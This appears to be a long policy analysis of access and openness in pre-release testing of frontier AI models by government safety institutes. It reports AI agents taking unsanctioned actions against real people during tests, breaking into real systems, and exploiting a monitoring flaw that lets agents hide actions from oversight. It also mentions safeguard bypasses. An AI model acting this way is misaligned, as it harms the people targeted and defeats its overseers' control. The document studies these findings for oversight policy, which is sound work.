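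Either full cooperation or none can therefore be stable. If the chance of a leak at the institute with many academics rises to 20%, shallow access is worth −3 to a developer before counting any penalty for refusal. When all its rivals cooperate and the penalty is 8, cooperating is better than refusing by 5, so the developer stays. When all its rivals have left, there is no penalty, so it leaves too. The first developer to leave faces the largest penalty, and each departure reduces the penalty for the next. An institute that opened up might thus see no refusals for a long time and then several in quick succession.

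Cooperation by rivals can also weaken a developer's incentive to cooperate, because a government test impresses customers less when every competitor has had one. The credibility a developer gains may therefore shrink as the penalty for refusing grows. Whether the overall incentive rises or falls depends on whether customers notice a developer that refused more than they notice those that took part.

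The threat of legislation works through the same penalty. If a testing law would cost a developer $100 million, and its refusal would raise the chance of such a law from 20% to 25%, then refusing costs it an expected $5 million. The threat has little effect if the law is coming anyway or if no government would pass one. It is also weaker when developers share the blame. A law would bind the whole industry, so each developer would prefer to let the others prevent it by cooperating, unless a single conspicuous refusal would be enough to get the law passed.

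Such a threat can also make developers less candid. ProMarket (2022) reported that regulatory and supervisory practices sometimes lead bank employees to obscure information. A developer that expected lawmakers to use its internal results to argue for regulation might similarly withhold them, even if the institute admitted no academics and published nothing. Legislators who wanted deep testing would do better to threaten a law if developers allow only short tests or leave out model versions, not only if they refuse testing outright.

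### What nobody has measured

The main numbers in the table have no reliable published values. Nobody has measured how often academics leak compared with officials under the same rules, and there is no good estimate of how much a leak from an institute would harm a developer. We also don't know how many customers a developer would lose by refusing a government test, or how much credibility it gains by agreeing to one.

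The choice between deep and shallow access depends on fewer unknowns than the choice between cooperating and refusing. In the example, the 3.3% threshold is 5 divided by 150, where 5 is the extra feedback from deep access minus the extra expected loss from publication, and 150 is the extra loss from a leak. Developers could estimate these quantities, but they would have a reason to exaggerate the losses. The institutes have better evidence in their access records, and could publish averages from before and after an unwelcome report without naming a company.

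## What academic critics have found about closed testing

The worked example of a developer's decision assumed that academics would make a test more useful to the developer. Critics of closed testing have published relevant evidence, but most of it is about flaws in the tests, and much less is about what academics would find if they took part. Much of the evidence also dates from 2024, when the institutes were new and had less access than they do now.

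### Interviews, document reviews and technical arguments

*Under the radar?* (2024), from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews conducted between January and April that year with 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, academic labs and civil society groups. They described a system in which developers chose whether to test their models and outsiders often needed an existing relationship with a company to get access. Sixteen interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and some of the experts presumably wanted more access for themselves.

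In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed outside researchers and reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They found that the developers decided who got access and for what purpose. Researchers who attacked a model to find its faults risked losing their accounts because they looked like malicious users to the developer. Midjourney, for example, had closed several accounts of people checking whether it would reproduce copyrighted material. Most of these findings concern products already on sale, so they are better evidence of how developers treat academics than of how institutes test unreleased models.

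The most systematic look at what testers publish is *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, including the institutes. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 on nine topics, such as how well it explained its method, its limitations and who the testers were. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on describing what was tested (1.25) and badly on describing the testers' access and resources (0.35). They scored worst on "integrity" (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Only three reports scored above zero on integrity, and those mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide human scores for comparison.

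These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for review if its writers stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, one of whom said that testers left out details about themselves because they lacked time or thought the technical details were enough. Some of the gaps may therefore have nothing to do with developers' demands for secrecy.

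The technical papers base their arguments on how tests work. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager listed what outside researchers need from a developer. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, the list included stable model versions, the ability to fine-tune, the probabilities behind each answer, and families of related models to compare. The following year, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more than "black-box" access, which only lets a tester send prompts and read the answers. Testers with black-box access have to guess which wording will defeat a safeguard, while "white-box" access to the model's internal calculations lets them work out which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to complying. Casper's group also wanted auditors to see documents about training, deployment and the developer's own tests.

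The probabilities matter because harmful answers may be rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries 50 times will probably see none and may call the model safe. A tester who can read the probabilities can sometimes detect the risk before the model gives a harmful answer.

Mythos 5.1 aside, the criticism that institutes can't get access to models is out of date, but the criticism that their access is too limited has held up better. In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen could write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without letting AISI test them first, and that the US institute had not yet tested anything. Both institutes have since tested unreleased models, some of them without safeguards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that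 some recent testers had received more time and could read the model's written reasoning. But they found that access was still inconsistent and that testers usually had days, not weeks.

The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because several of the papers share authors. Casper co-wrote four of them: the 2024 paper on black-box access, *Audit Cards*, the Charnock paper and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Bucknall and Trager are also among that last paper's 48 authors, though it notes that not every author endorses every claim.

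### Outsiders cannot repeat the tests

To repeat a test, a second team needs the same model, questions, settings and supporting software. Academics often lack one of these even for models on sale. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most of the six developers neither made clear which version of a model a user was getting nor kept that version stable. Developers also put filters around their models that they can change quickly. Two image generators, OpenAI's Dall-E and Google's Gemini, had added words to users' prompts so that pictures of people would be more diverse. An academic who gets a new result from such a system may have found a change in the filter rather than the model.

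The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that outside researchers sometimes get lower scores than a model's makers report, and that many developers publish too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate the test. The developers' scores could still be right, because developers may be better at getting good results from their own models.

Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 tasks in an institute's test, and 24 of 50 when academics run the same test after launch. Chance alone could easily explain the difference, and so could a new filter or less skilful prompting. With the institute's raw records, the academics could see which tasks changed from success to failure and what the model did differently.

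Outsiders could rescore a test from raw records, but they would need the model to rerun it. The best solution is therefore to let vetted researchers repeat the work through the institute. Charnock and colleagues add that these researchers would need continued access to the same version after the developer had replaced it. Releasing the testing software is enough to let outsiders rerun tests on a model that anyone can download, but the public version of a closed model may have different safeguards from the one the institute tested. A seconded academic could repeat the test inside the institute and catch mistakes, although readers would have to trust that this had happened. Outsiders would at least know which model to try if the published results named it, but not if they were anonymised.

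The obvious objection to releasing test records is that some are too dangerous to publish, and redacting the method of an attack may remove what another scientist needs to check. Test questions also lose their value once published, as two of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees warned. The institute itself suggested that governments keep some test details and data confidential, but admitted that this was bad for public accountability.

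Both replies are strong arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker ones against letting a second team repeat the test under the same security rules. An institute could also publish its questions when it stops using them. New models quickly make old tests too easy, so there would be plenty to publish, though questions about biological weapons might stay dangerous long after they had stopped being useful for testing.

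### The tester needs the developer's goodwill

One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that testers' independence may suffer when their access depends on a relationship with the company. Another feared that companies would pick the testers they expected to be most lenient, and a third feared that companies would keep editorial control over what testers published. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues still found that developers usually gave access to confidential information through custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw. A developer could substantially influence when a test under such a contract took place, what it covered and what was made public.

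Because governments fund them, the institutes don't need repeat business from developers as private evaluation firms do, but they still need access to developers' next models. None of these studies documents an institute softening a report to keep that access.

Opening an institute to academics can't fully remove this dependence while access remains voluntary. Academics admitted through the institute would need the same developer's consent, and a university lab that needed the developer's models for its next few papers might be more reluctant to offend it than a civil servant would. Several independent teams of vetted researchers with a right to publish would still help, because a developer would find it harder to influence all of them. Seconding academics to the institute would do little, since the institute would still control the report. Results that name the model at least let people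 compare what the institute wrote with how the model behaves after release.

The institutes could more easily fix part of the problem by publishing the terms of their agreements, including any right of the developer to review a report. This would raise their integrity scores from zero without revealing anything about a model.

Academics have their own interests. A startling failure makes a better paper than an uneventful test, and a researcher may want to publish before the developer has fixed the fault. Some academics also depend on the companies. Harrington and Vermeulen reported that OpenAI had donated $1.25 million in model credits, and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits, to a US government programme that shares them among researchers. Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might get more work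 if its proposals were adopted. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that existing evaluations served "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the public.

One of its interviewees suggested that testers publicly declare their plans before they start, so that they can't quietly drop an unwelcome result. This would restrain both institutes and academics. For an unreleased model, the tester would have to file the plan privately and publish it after launch.

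### A few organisations choose the questions

OpenAI gave about 50 outside researchers early access to GPT-4, and admitted that the group leaned towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and Britain. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, Anthropic and Inflection mostly invited experts on risks the companies already considered important, particularly biosecurity. Choosing experts this way is sensible for investigating known dangers but poor for finding ones that nobody at the company has thought of. Harrington and Vermeulen warned against leaving outside research to any single organisation, such as an AI safety institute.

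The Ada Lovelace Institute found that safety tests across the field concentrated on text and neglected images, audio and video, and that the people most likely to suffer from a model's faults rarely helped design the tests. Involving more academics would broaden the expertise but would not necessarily help those people much.

Letting vetted researchers bring their own questions to the institute would be the most direct way to give outsiders a say in what it tests. Released software lets outsiders write new tests, but only for models they can access. Raw records are less helpful, because logs of attempted cyberattacks, for example, contain little about bias in hiring. Publishing more results, with or without names, tells people what the institute chose to ask but gives them no say in it. A seconded academic might persuade colleagues to look at something new, but the institute could still refuse.

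An institute that its government set up to look for severe dangers can fairly reply that it doesn't have to make room for every good research question. Each extra study also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept that this is a real constraint and suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate the testers.

Many of the neglected questions can be studied without an unreleased model. Harrington and Vermeulen advised researchers studying the safety of a model already in use to test the public version, partly because a company might supply a slightly different one through a special research channel. Academics have a stronger claim to early access when a model could do serious harm before they had finished testing the public version.

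### The public cannot tell a thorough test from a light one

AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Someone who knows only that AISI tested a model before launch can't tell how long the test lasted. Access also matters, because an experienced team testing a model without safeguards may learn more in four days than a team restricted to the public version learns in a month. That is a reason to report both the length of a test and the access the testers had.

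Only seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored gave any information about the testers' access and resources. AISI's scores rose during 2024. One of its reports from the first half of the year averaged 0.67 across the nine points, and its joint reports with the US institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, published late in the year, each averaged about 1.2. OpenAI's own report on o1 averaged 0.89. The joint reports still gave minimal information about access, and all three scored zero for integrity.

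An institute could fix this without admitting academics by attaching a short statement to each named result saying how deep its access had been. Anonymised results with the same details would show whether testing in general was getting shallower, but not which developer was responsible. Releasing software wouldn't help. Raw records wouldn't be enough by themselves, because a complete log of a one-week test wouldn't show that the testers had asked for four weeks.

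Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access that could serve as a label. The lowest is black-box access with little information about the model, which they thought might suit a minor update. The middle level adds some internal signals and substantial information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. The highest gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a launch decision that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels based on how much confidence an audit gives readers. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet do.

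The usual objections to openness are weak here. Reporting how long a test lasted does not tell anyone how to carry out an attack, and publishing it after launch does not give away test questions. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reports take up testers' time and that readers would struggle to verify them. A developer might also dislike a label that made its cooperation look half-hearted, but in the worked example that kind of publicity restored deep access.

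### Most critics want access from developers

Most of the critics do not ask the institutes for access. Bucknall and Trager's list specified a research service that developers would run. Harrington and Vermeulen addressed seven of their eight recommendations to industry. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give outside testers more access. AISI is one of those testers, so their argument supports deeper access for the institutes as much as for anyone else. Staufer and colleagues mainly ask for better reports.

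Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to deal with developers directly. They argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The auditors would see those details under strict terms and publish a summary or a redacted report, while company boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. This arrangement is much closer to how the institutes already work than to releasing raw records. Brundage and colleagues object more to the developer's influence over the tester than to confidentiality.

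A developer could agree to all of this without an institute sharing any secrets with a university, or refuse all of it and still welcome AISI. The critics' evidence therefore supports the claim that closed testing has scientific drawbacks, but it offers little basis for judging whether opening an institute to academics would make developers withdraw.

The exception is Harrington and Vermeulen's eighth recommendation, that an independent body choose and vet researchers and authorise their access to models, including unreleased ones. They named AISI as a possible host. They doubted that developers would agree, because developers were reluctant to work with AISI at the time, and thought a law might be necessary.

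These studies' account of that reluctance is some of their most relevant evidence, although it comes second-hand from press reports of early 2024. Developers reportedly worried that giving Britain access would set a precedent for other countries. They also complained that AISI was not transparent enough with them, and asked how it ran its tests, how long the tests would take and how it would give feedback. Neither complaint was about academics.

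## What developers did after institutes published results

Developers made those complaints in early 2024, before AISI had published its first technical results. Some companies did not give AISI their models then, even though it was about as discreet as it has ever been. AISI has since published awkward findings that name OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can check what each company did with its next model.

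This evidence is observational. AISI chose what to publish and when, and other things changed over the same period, especially the American government's attitude to sharing models with foreigners. But the record covers what companies did, so it is better evidence than their statements or a model with invented numbers.

Most of the publication dates in the table come from AISI's own list. The access in the last column came after each publication, but not necessarily because of it.

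| Date | What AISI had published | Access that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | No technical results | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly released models that AISI had not tested |
| 20 May 2024 | Anonymised results for public models | Anthropic and OpenAI each gave AISI and its US counterpart a model before release |
| 19 Nov and 18 Dec 2024 | Named joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Both companies gave in-depth access in 2025 |
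| 26 Nov 2025 | Tests of three Claude models for misaligned behaviour | Anthropic supplied unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| 18 Dec 2025 | Frontier AI Trends Report, on the whole field | As above |
| April and May 2026 | Named results on the hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra |
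| 4 Aug 2026 | Unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 Sept 2026 | Unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before release |
| 1 Dec 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network | Too early to tell |

### Access improved as AISI began naming models

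AISI announced on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, so at least one developer was already cooperating. The results published that May are of little use for testing how developers react to publication, because they were anonymised and readers couldn't tell which company to blame. Better evidence comes from the joint reports that AISI and its US counterpart published on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. If developers disliked being named enough to withdraw, access should have got worse in 2025, but the deep access that Anthropic described came that year.

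However, both companies had signed their agreements with the US institute three months before the first named report, and they may have accepted named reports as part of the deal. If so, the 2025 record shows that developers will tolerate publicity they agreed to in advance, but not how they would react to an unexpected paper by an academic.

Some of what AISI published next was less comfortable. In November 2025 it reported on whether three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, would act against their users' intentions. Its Frontier AI Trends Report followed in December. In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. It also said that safeguards had improved, with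 AISI's testers now needing several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems.

Anthropic kept cooperating with AISI. AISI tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research, as part of what it called an "ongoing collaboration". When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the US with access to it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days later.

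### Some alarming results are good publicity

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, and did so in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in six of ten. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. The UK government warned business leaders in an open letter that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had previously assessed.

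Anthropic might not have minded this. It had claimed that Mythos was too powerful for general release, and a government institute had confirmed that the model was unusually powerful. OpenAI could also take some pride in AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks.

Reports about capability are therefore a poor test of the case for discretion. A developer has much more reason to resent a report that its safeguards failed or that its model misbehaved, and AISI has published far fewer reports of that kind about named models.

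### The American export restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, an outside finding led the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to order the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

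Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explained that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

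The finding behind all this reportedly came from a company, Amazon. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) said that an Amazon researcher had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the finding to the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part when a congresswoman asked him. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

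Losing two new models for a fortnight is far worse for a developer than a bad headline. In the worked example, a damaging publication cost $20 million, and a ban like this could cost a large company many times that. An institute with more testers will probably produce more findings, any of which might reach an official who wants to act on it. Developers therefore have a sensible reason to limit how deeply outsiders can test their models, whatever they think of academics.

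However, the paper that reportedly triggered the order was private, so secrecy did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read it. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she thought the paper proved much less than the government believed. The models had answered requests to repair faulty code, and Anthropic couldn't prevent that without making them worse at repairing code. She and 41 others in the security industry signed an open letter against the restrictions. If the paper had been public, more of them could have challenged it in detail, so openness can help a developer when the finding against it is weak.

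Kessler's testimony also suggests that a developer may have more to fear from a government institute than from an academic who publishes, because even a discreet institute reports to the people who can ban a model. When members of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, which is in the same department. He did not say what CAISI had found, or whether it had tested Fable 5 before the order.

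He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the government's voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. Companies that share models after that warning may not be doing so out of goodwill, so CAISI could probably admit some academics without losing its access, but AISI has no such threat to rely on.

In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Another speaker claimed that AISI had also found ways round the safeguards, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models regardless. The minister did not confirm or deny this. If the claim is true, a flaw that AISI reported in confidence did Anthropic much less harm than one that Amazon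 reported to the American government, which is a point in favour of discretion. But Anthropic seems to have benefited because AISI didn't prompt Washington to act, and AISI could show the same restraint with a few vetted professors on its staff.

The order also worried other countries' institutes. According to the head of South Korea's institute, delegates from these institutes met in Seoul that July and asked to see relevant US government information before Washington took any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

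### The August report and Mythos 5.1

AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, so the June order had not cut off its access for long. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. A week later, it announced in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test.

This had happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

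The report was embarrassing for AISI as well. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. Anthropic also made the point about internet access in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, and said it was analysing the incident in depth. The next day it released Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not been able to test.

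The Financial Times called Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the refusals of 2024, but skipping the tests did break with Anthropic's recent practice.

Of the recorded cases, this one also comes closest to what the argument for discretion predicts. AISI published a damaging report, and within a month Anthropic, which fared worst in it, withheld its next major model from the agency. Anthropic has not connected the decision with AISI's findings, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

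There is a fair amount of evidence against this reading. OpenAI appeared in the same report, and AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later, before its public release. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI accounted for only two of the 19 actions and so had less reason to be annoyed. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides stronger evidence. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but The Next Web reported that it did not have Mythos 5.1 either. ENISA had nothing to do with the August report, so annoyance about that report can't explain why Anthropic left ENISA out.

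Anthropic had also disclosed separate incidents in which its models got into real computer systems, and at about this time it signed an agreement for another tester, METR, to investigate them. METR received wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. Anthropic said it planned to study the transcripts from AISI's incident too. Anthropic probably would not have given METR this access if it had turned against outside scrutiny, but METR is American, and Anthropic had negotiated the terms.

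Another possibility is that Anthropic trusted AISI to be discreet but had lost some confidence in its security after AISI's agents acted against real people from AISI's own systems. On 1 October AISI described changes it had made to the security of its tests and said there was more to do. No public statement gives security as the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. If security was part of the reason, developers would probably worry much less about academics working inside AISI's systems than about academics running models on university computers.

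### The White House request

The most likely explanation is that the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to wait for an American review before giving AISI new models. Politico reported the request on 24 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

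A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it would already have applied to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's announcement of that model is consistent with this. According to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, Anthropic said that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Anthropic seems to have written this for the launch, before the press had noticed that AISI lacked access, so it probably wasn't making excuses. The statement suggests that Anthropic wanted Washington's approval before giving foreign partners access.

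GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit this account easily, because AISI got it before release although the policy supposedly covered every new model. Perhaps American officials had finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Or OpenAI may have been less willing to wait, or the official may have described a new policy as an old one.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, telling a parliamentary committee that month that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". His wording would let AISI miss quite a few models and still claim to be testing the ones that mattered. He also credited AISI's access to trust, even in the month when Washington was interfering with that access.

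The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI models before release (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI published another unflattering report about an OpenAI model on 28 September, while the request was still in force, so the reason for the reversal can't have been a promise by AISI to stop publishing such results.

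The reversal allowed Anthropic to share its models with AISI again but did not require it to. The Next Web had suggested watching whether Anthropic gave AISI its next frontier model. That would have been a good test if the White House had not intervened, but by the time Opus 5.5 came out, a refusal could have been the White House's decision rather than Anthropic's.

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington would eventually take sole charge of reviewing frontier models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that no serious British strategy could rely on AISI for more than another two years. If he is right, excluding academics would be a large sacrifice for a privilege that AISI might not keep.

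### OpenAI kept supplying models

AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks target an organisation through software or services it relies on. The finding must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, which had begun releasing the model less than four weeks earlier.

OpenAI still gave AISI access to the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of the model before its release. TRT Haber put the release about two weeks before AISI's report of 1 December, so AISI probably tested the model in October or November, after the September report, although OpenAI could have promised the access earlier.

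AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In results from December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

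AISI also published a long list of caveats, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarised. The network had no human defenders, some of Windows' protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. These details help academics criticise the test and make the report fairer to the developer, and AISI could publish them without revealing anything about the model's inner workings.

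AISI built Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI therefore already involves people from outside government in at least some of its tests of unreleased models. But helping to build a network doesn't require access to the model, so academics who wanted to help in that way would be asking for much less than those who wanted to study the model itself.

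AISI also tested models without the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI puts on its public versions. This is some of the best available evidence that cooperation did not become shallower after an unwelcome report, because a version without safeguards is one of the first things an annoyed developer could withhold.

OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate that autumn. On 23 September, Australian officials disclosed that one of its agents had broken into a government health portal in June. After that, refusing to let a friendly government test the next model would have looked terrible. The penalty for refusal, in the worked example's terms, was unusually high, and OpenAI might react differently to a bad report in a year without such an incident.

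### Few cases, several causes

Only the August and September reports described misbehaviour by a named, closed model from one of these companies and were clearly unwelcome to that company. Anthropic withheld its next major model after the August report, while OpenAI supplied one after each report. If such a report made a developer withhold its next model half the time, which would be a disaster for an institute, OpenAI would still have had a one in four chance of supplying both models. OpenAI's cooperation is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out even a large effect.

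AISI also publishes only a selection of its results. If it leaves out those that would anger developers most, the public sees mainly the reports that developers can tolerate. The claim in the House of Lords about Fable 5, if true, concerned the kind of finding that would be left out. An academic with the right to publish might include such findings.

CAISI publishes less than AISI, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. This is weak evidence that publishing less earns an institute better access, because developers have other strong reasons to cooperate with CAISI. It is American, and it belongs to the department that had banned Anthropic's models in June.

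Changes in the depth of access are even harder to see. Readers of even an unusually detailed report cannot work out how long OpenAI gave AISI to test GPT-6.2 Astra. The model took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, so 12 attempts run one after another would have taken about 185 hours, or nearly eight days. But AISI could have run them all at once and finished in a day or two, and it could have run some of them after the release. In July 2026 AISI described attacking the internal systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models, which suggests that its access was deep shortly before the August report. It has published nothing since showing whether Anthropic still allows this.

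AISI itself published all of these reports, so developers' tolerance of them is better evidence of how they would react to academics working under AISI's rules than to academics who control their own publications. A more direct test would be to let outside researchers study a closed model on agreed terms and publish their findings, then see whether the developer gives them access again.

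## Trials of controlled access for outside researchers

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI hosted two outside researchers to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. One came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that evaluate AI systems. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

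METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. They published in October, ten weeks after the work ended. By then OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the patches.

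In November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for further assessments. By then METR and Redwood had also documented how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). So OpenAI let METR back in after two sets of embarrassing findings. OpenAI's decision is better evidence than AISI's record in one respect, because METR is not a government body and OpenAI would have risked less by dropping it. But METR is not a university either, and OpenAI had a lot of control over what the public read about the summer's work.

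Developers kept similar control in an earlier exercise, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public version.

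### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, and that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the same limit applies to any institute that sees a model only just before release.

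Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within five weeks. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

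Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its rivals. METR's embedded team also cannot share its work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the confidential material and publish evidence and conclusions. An institute could offer vetted academics a similar arrangement.

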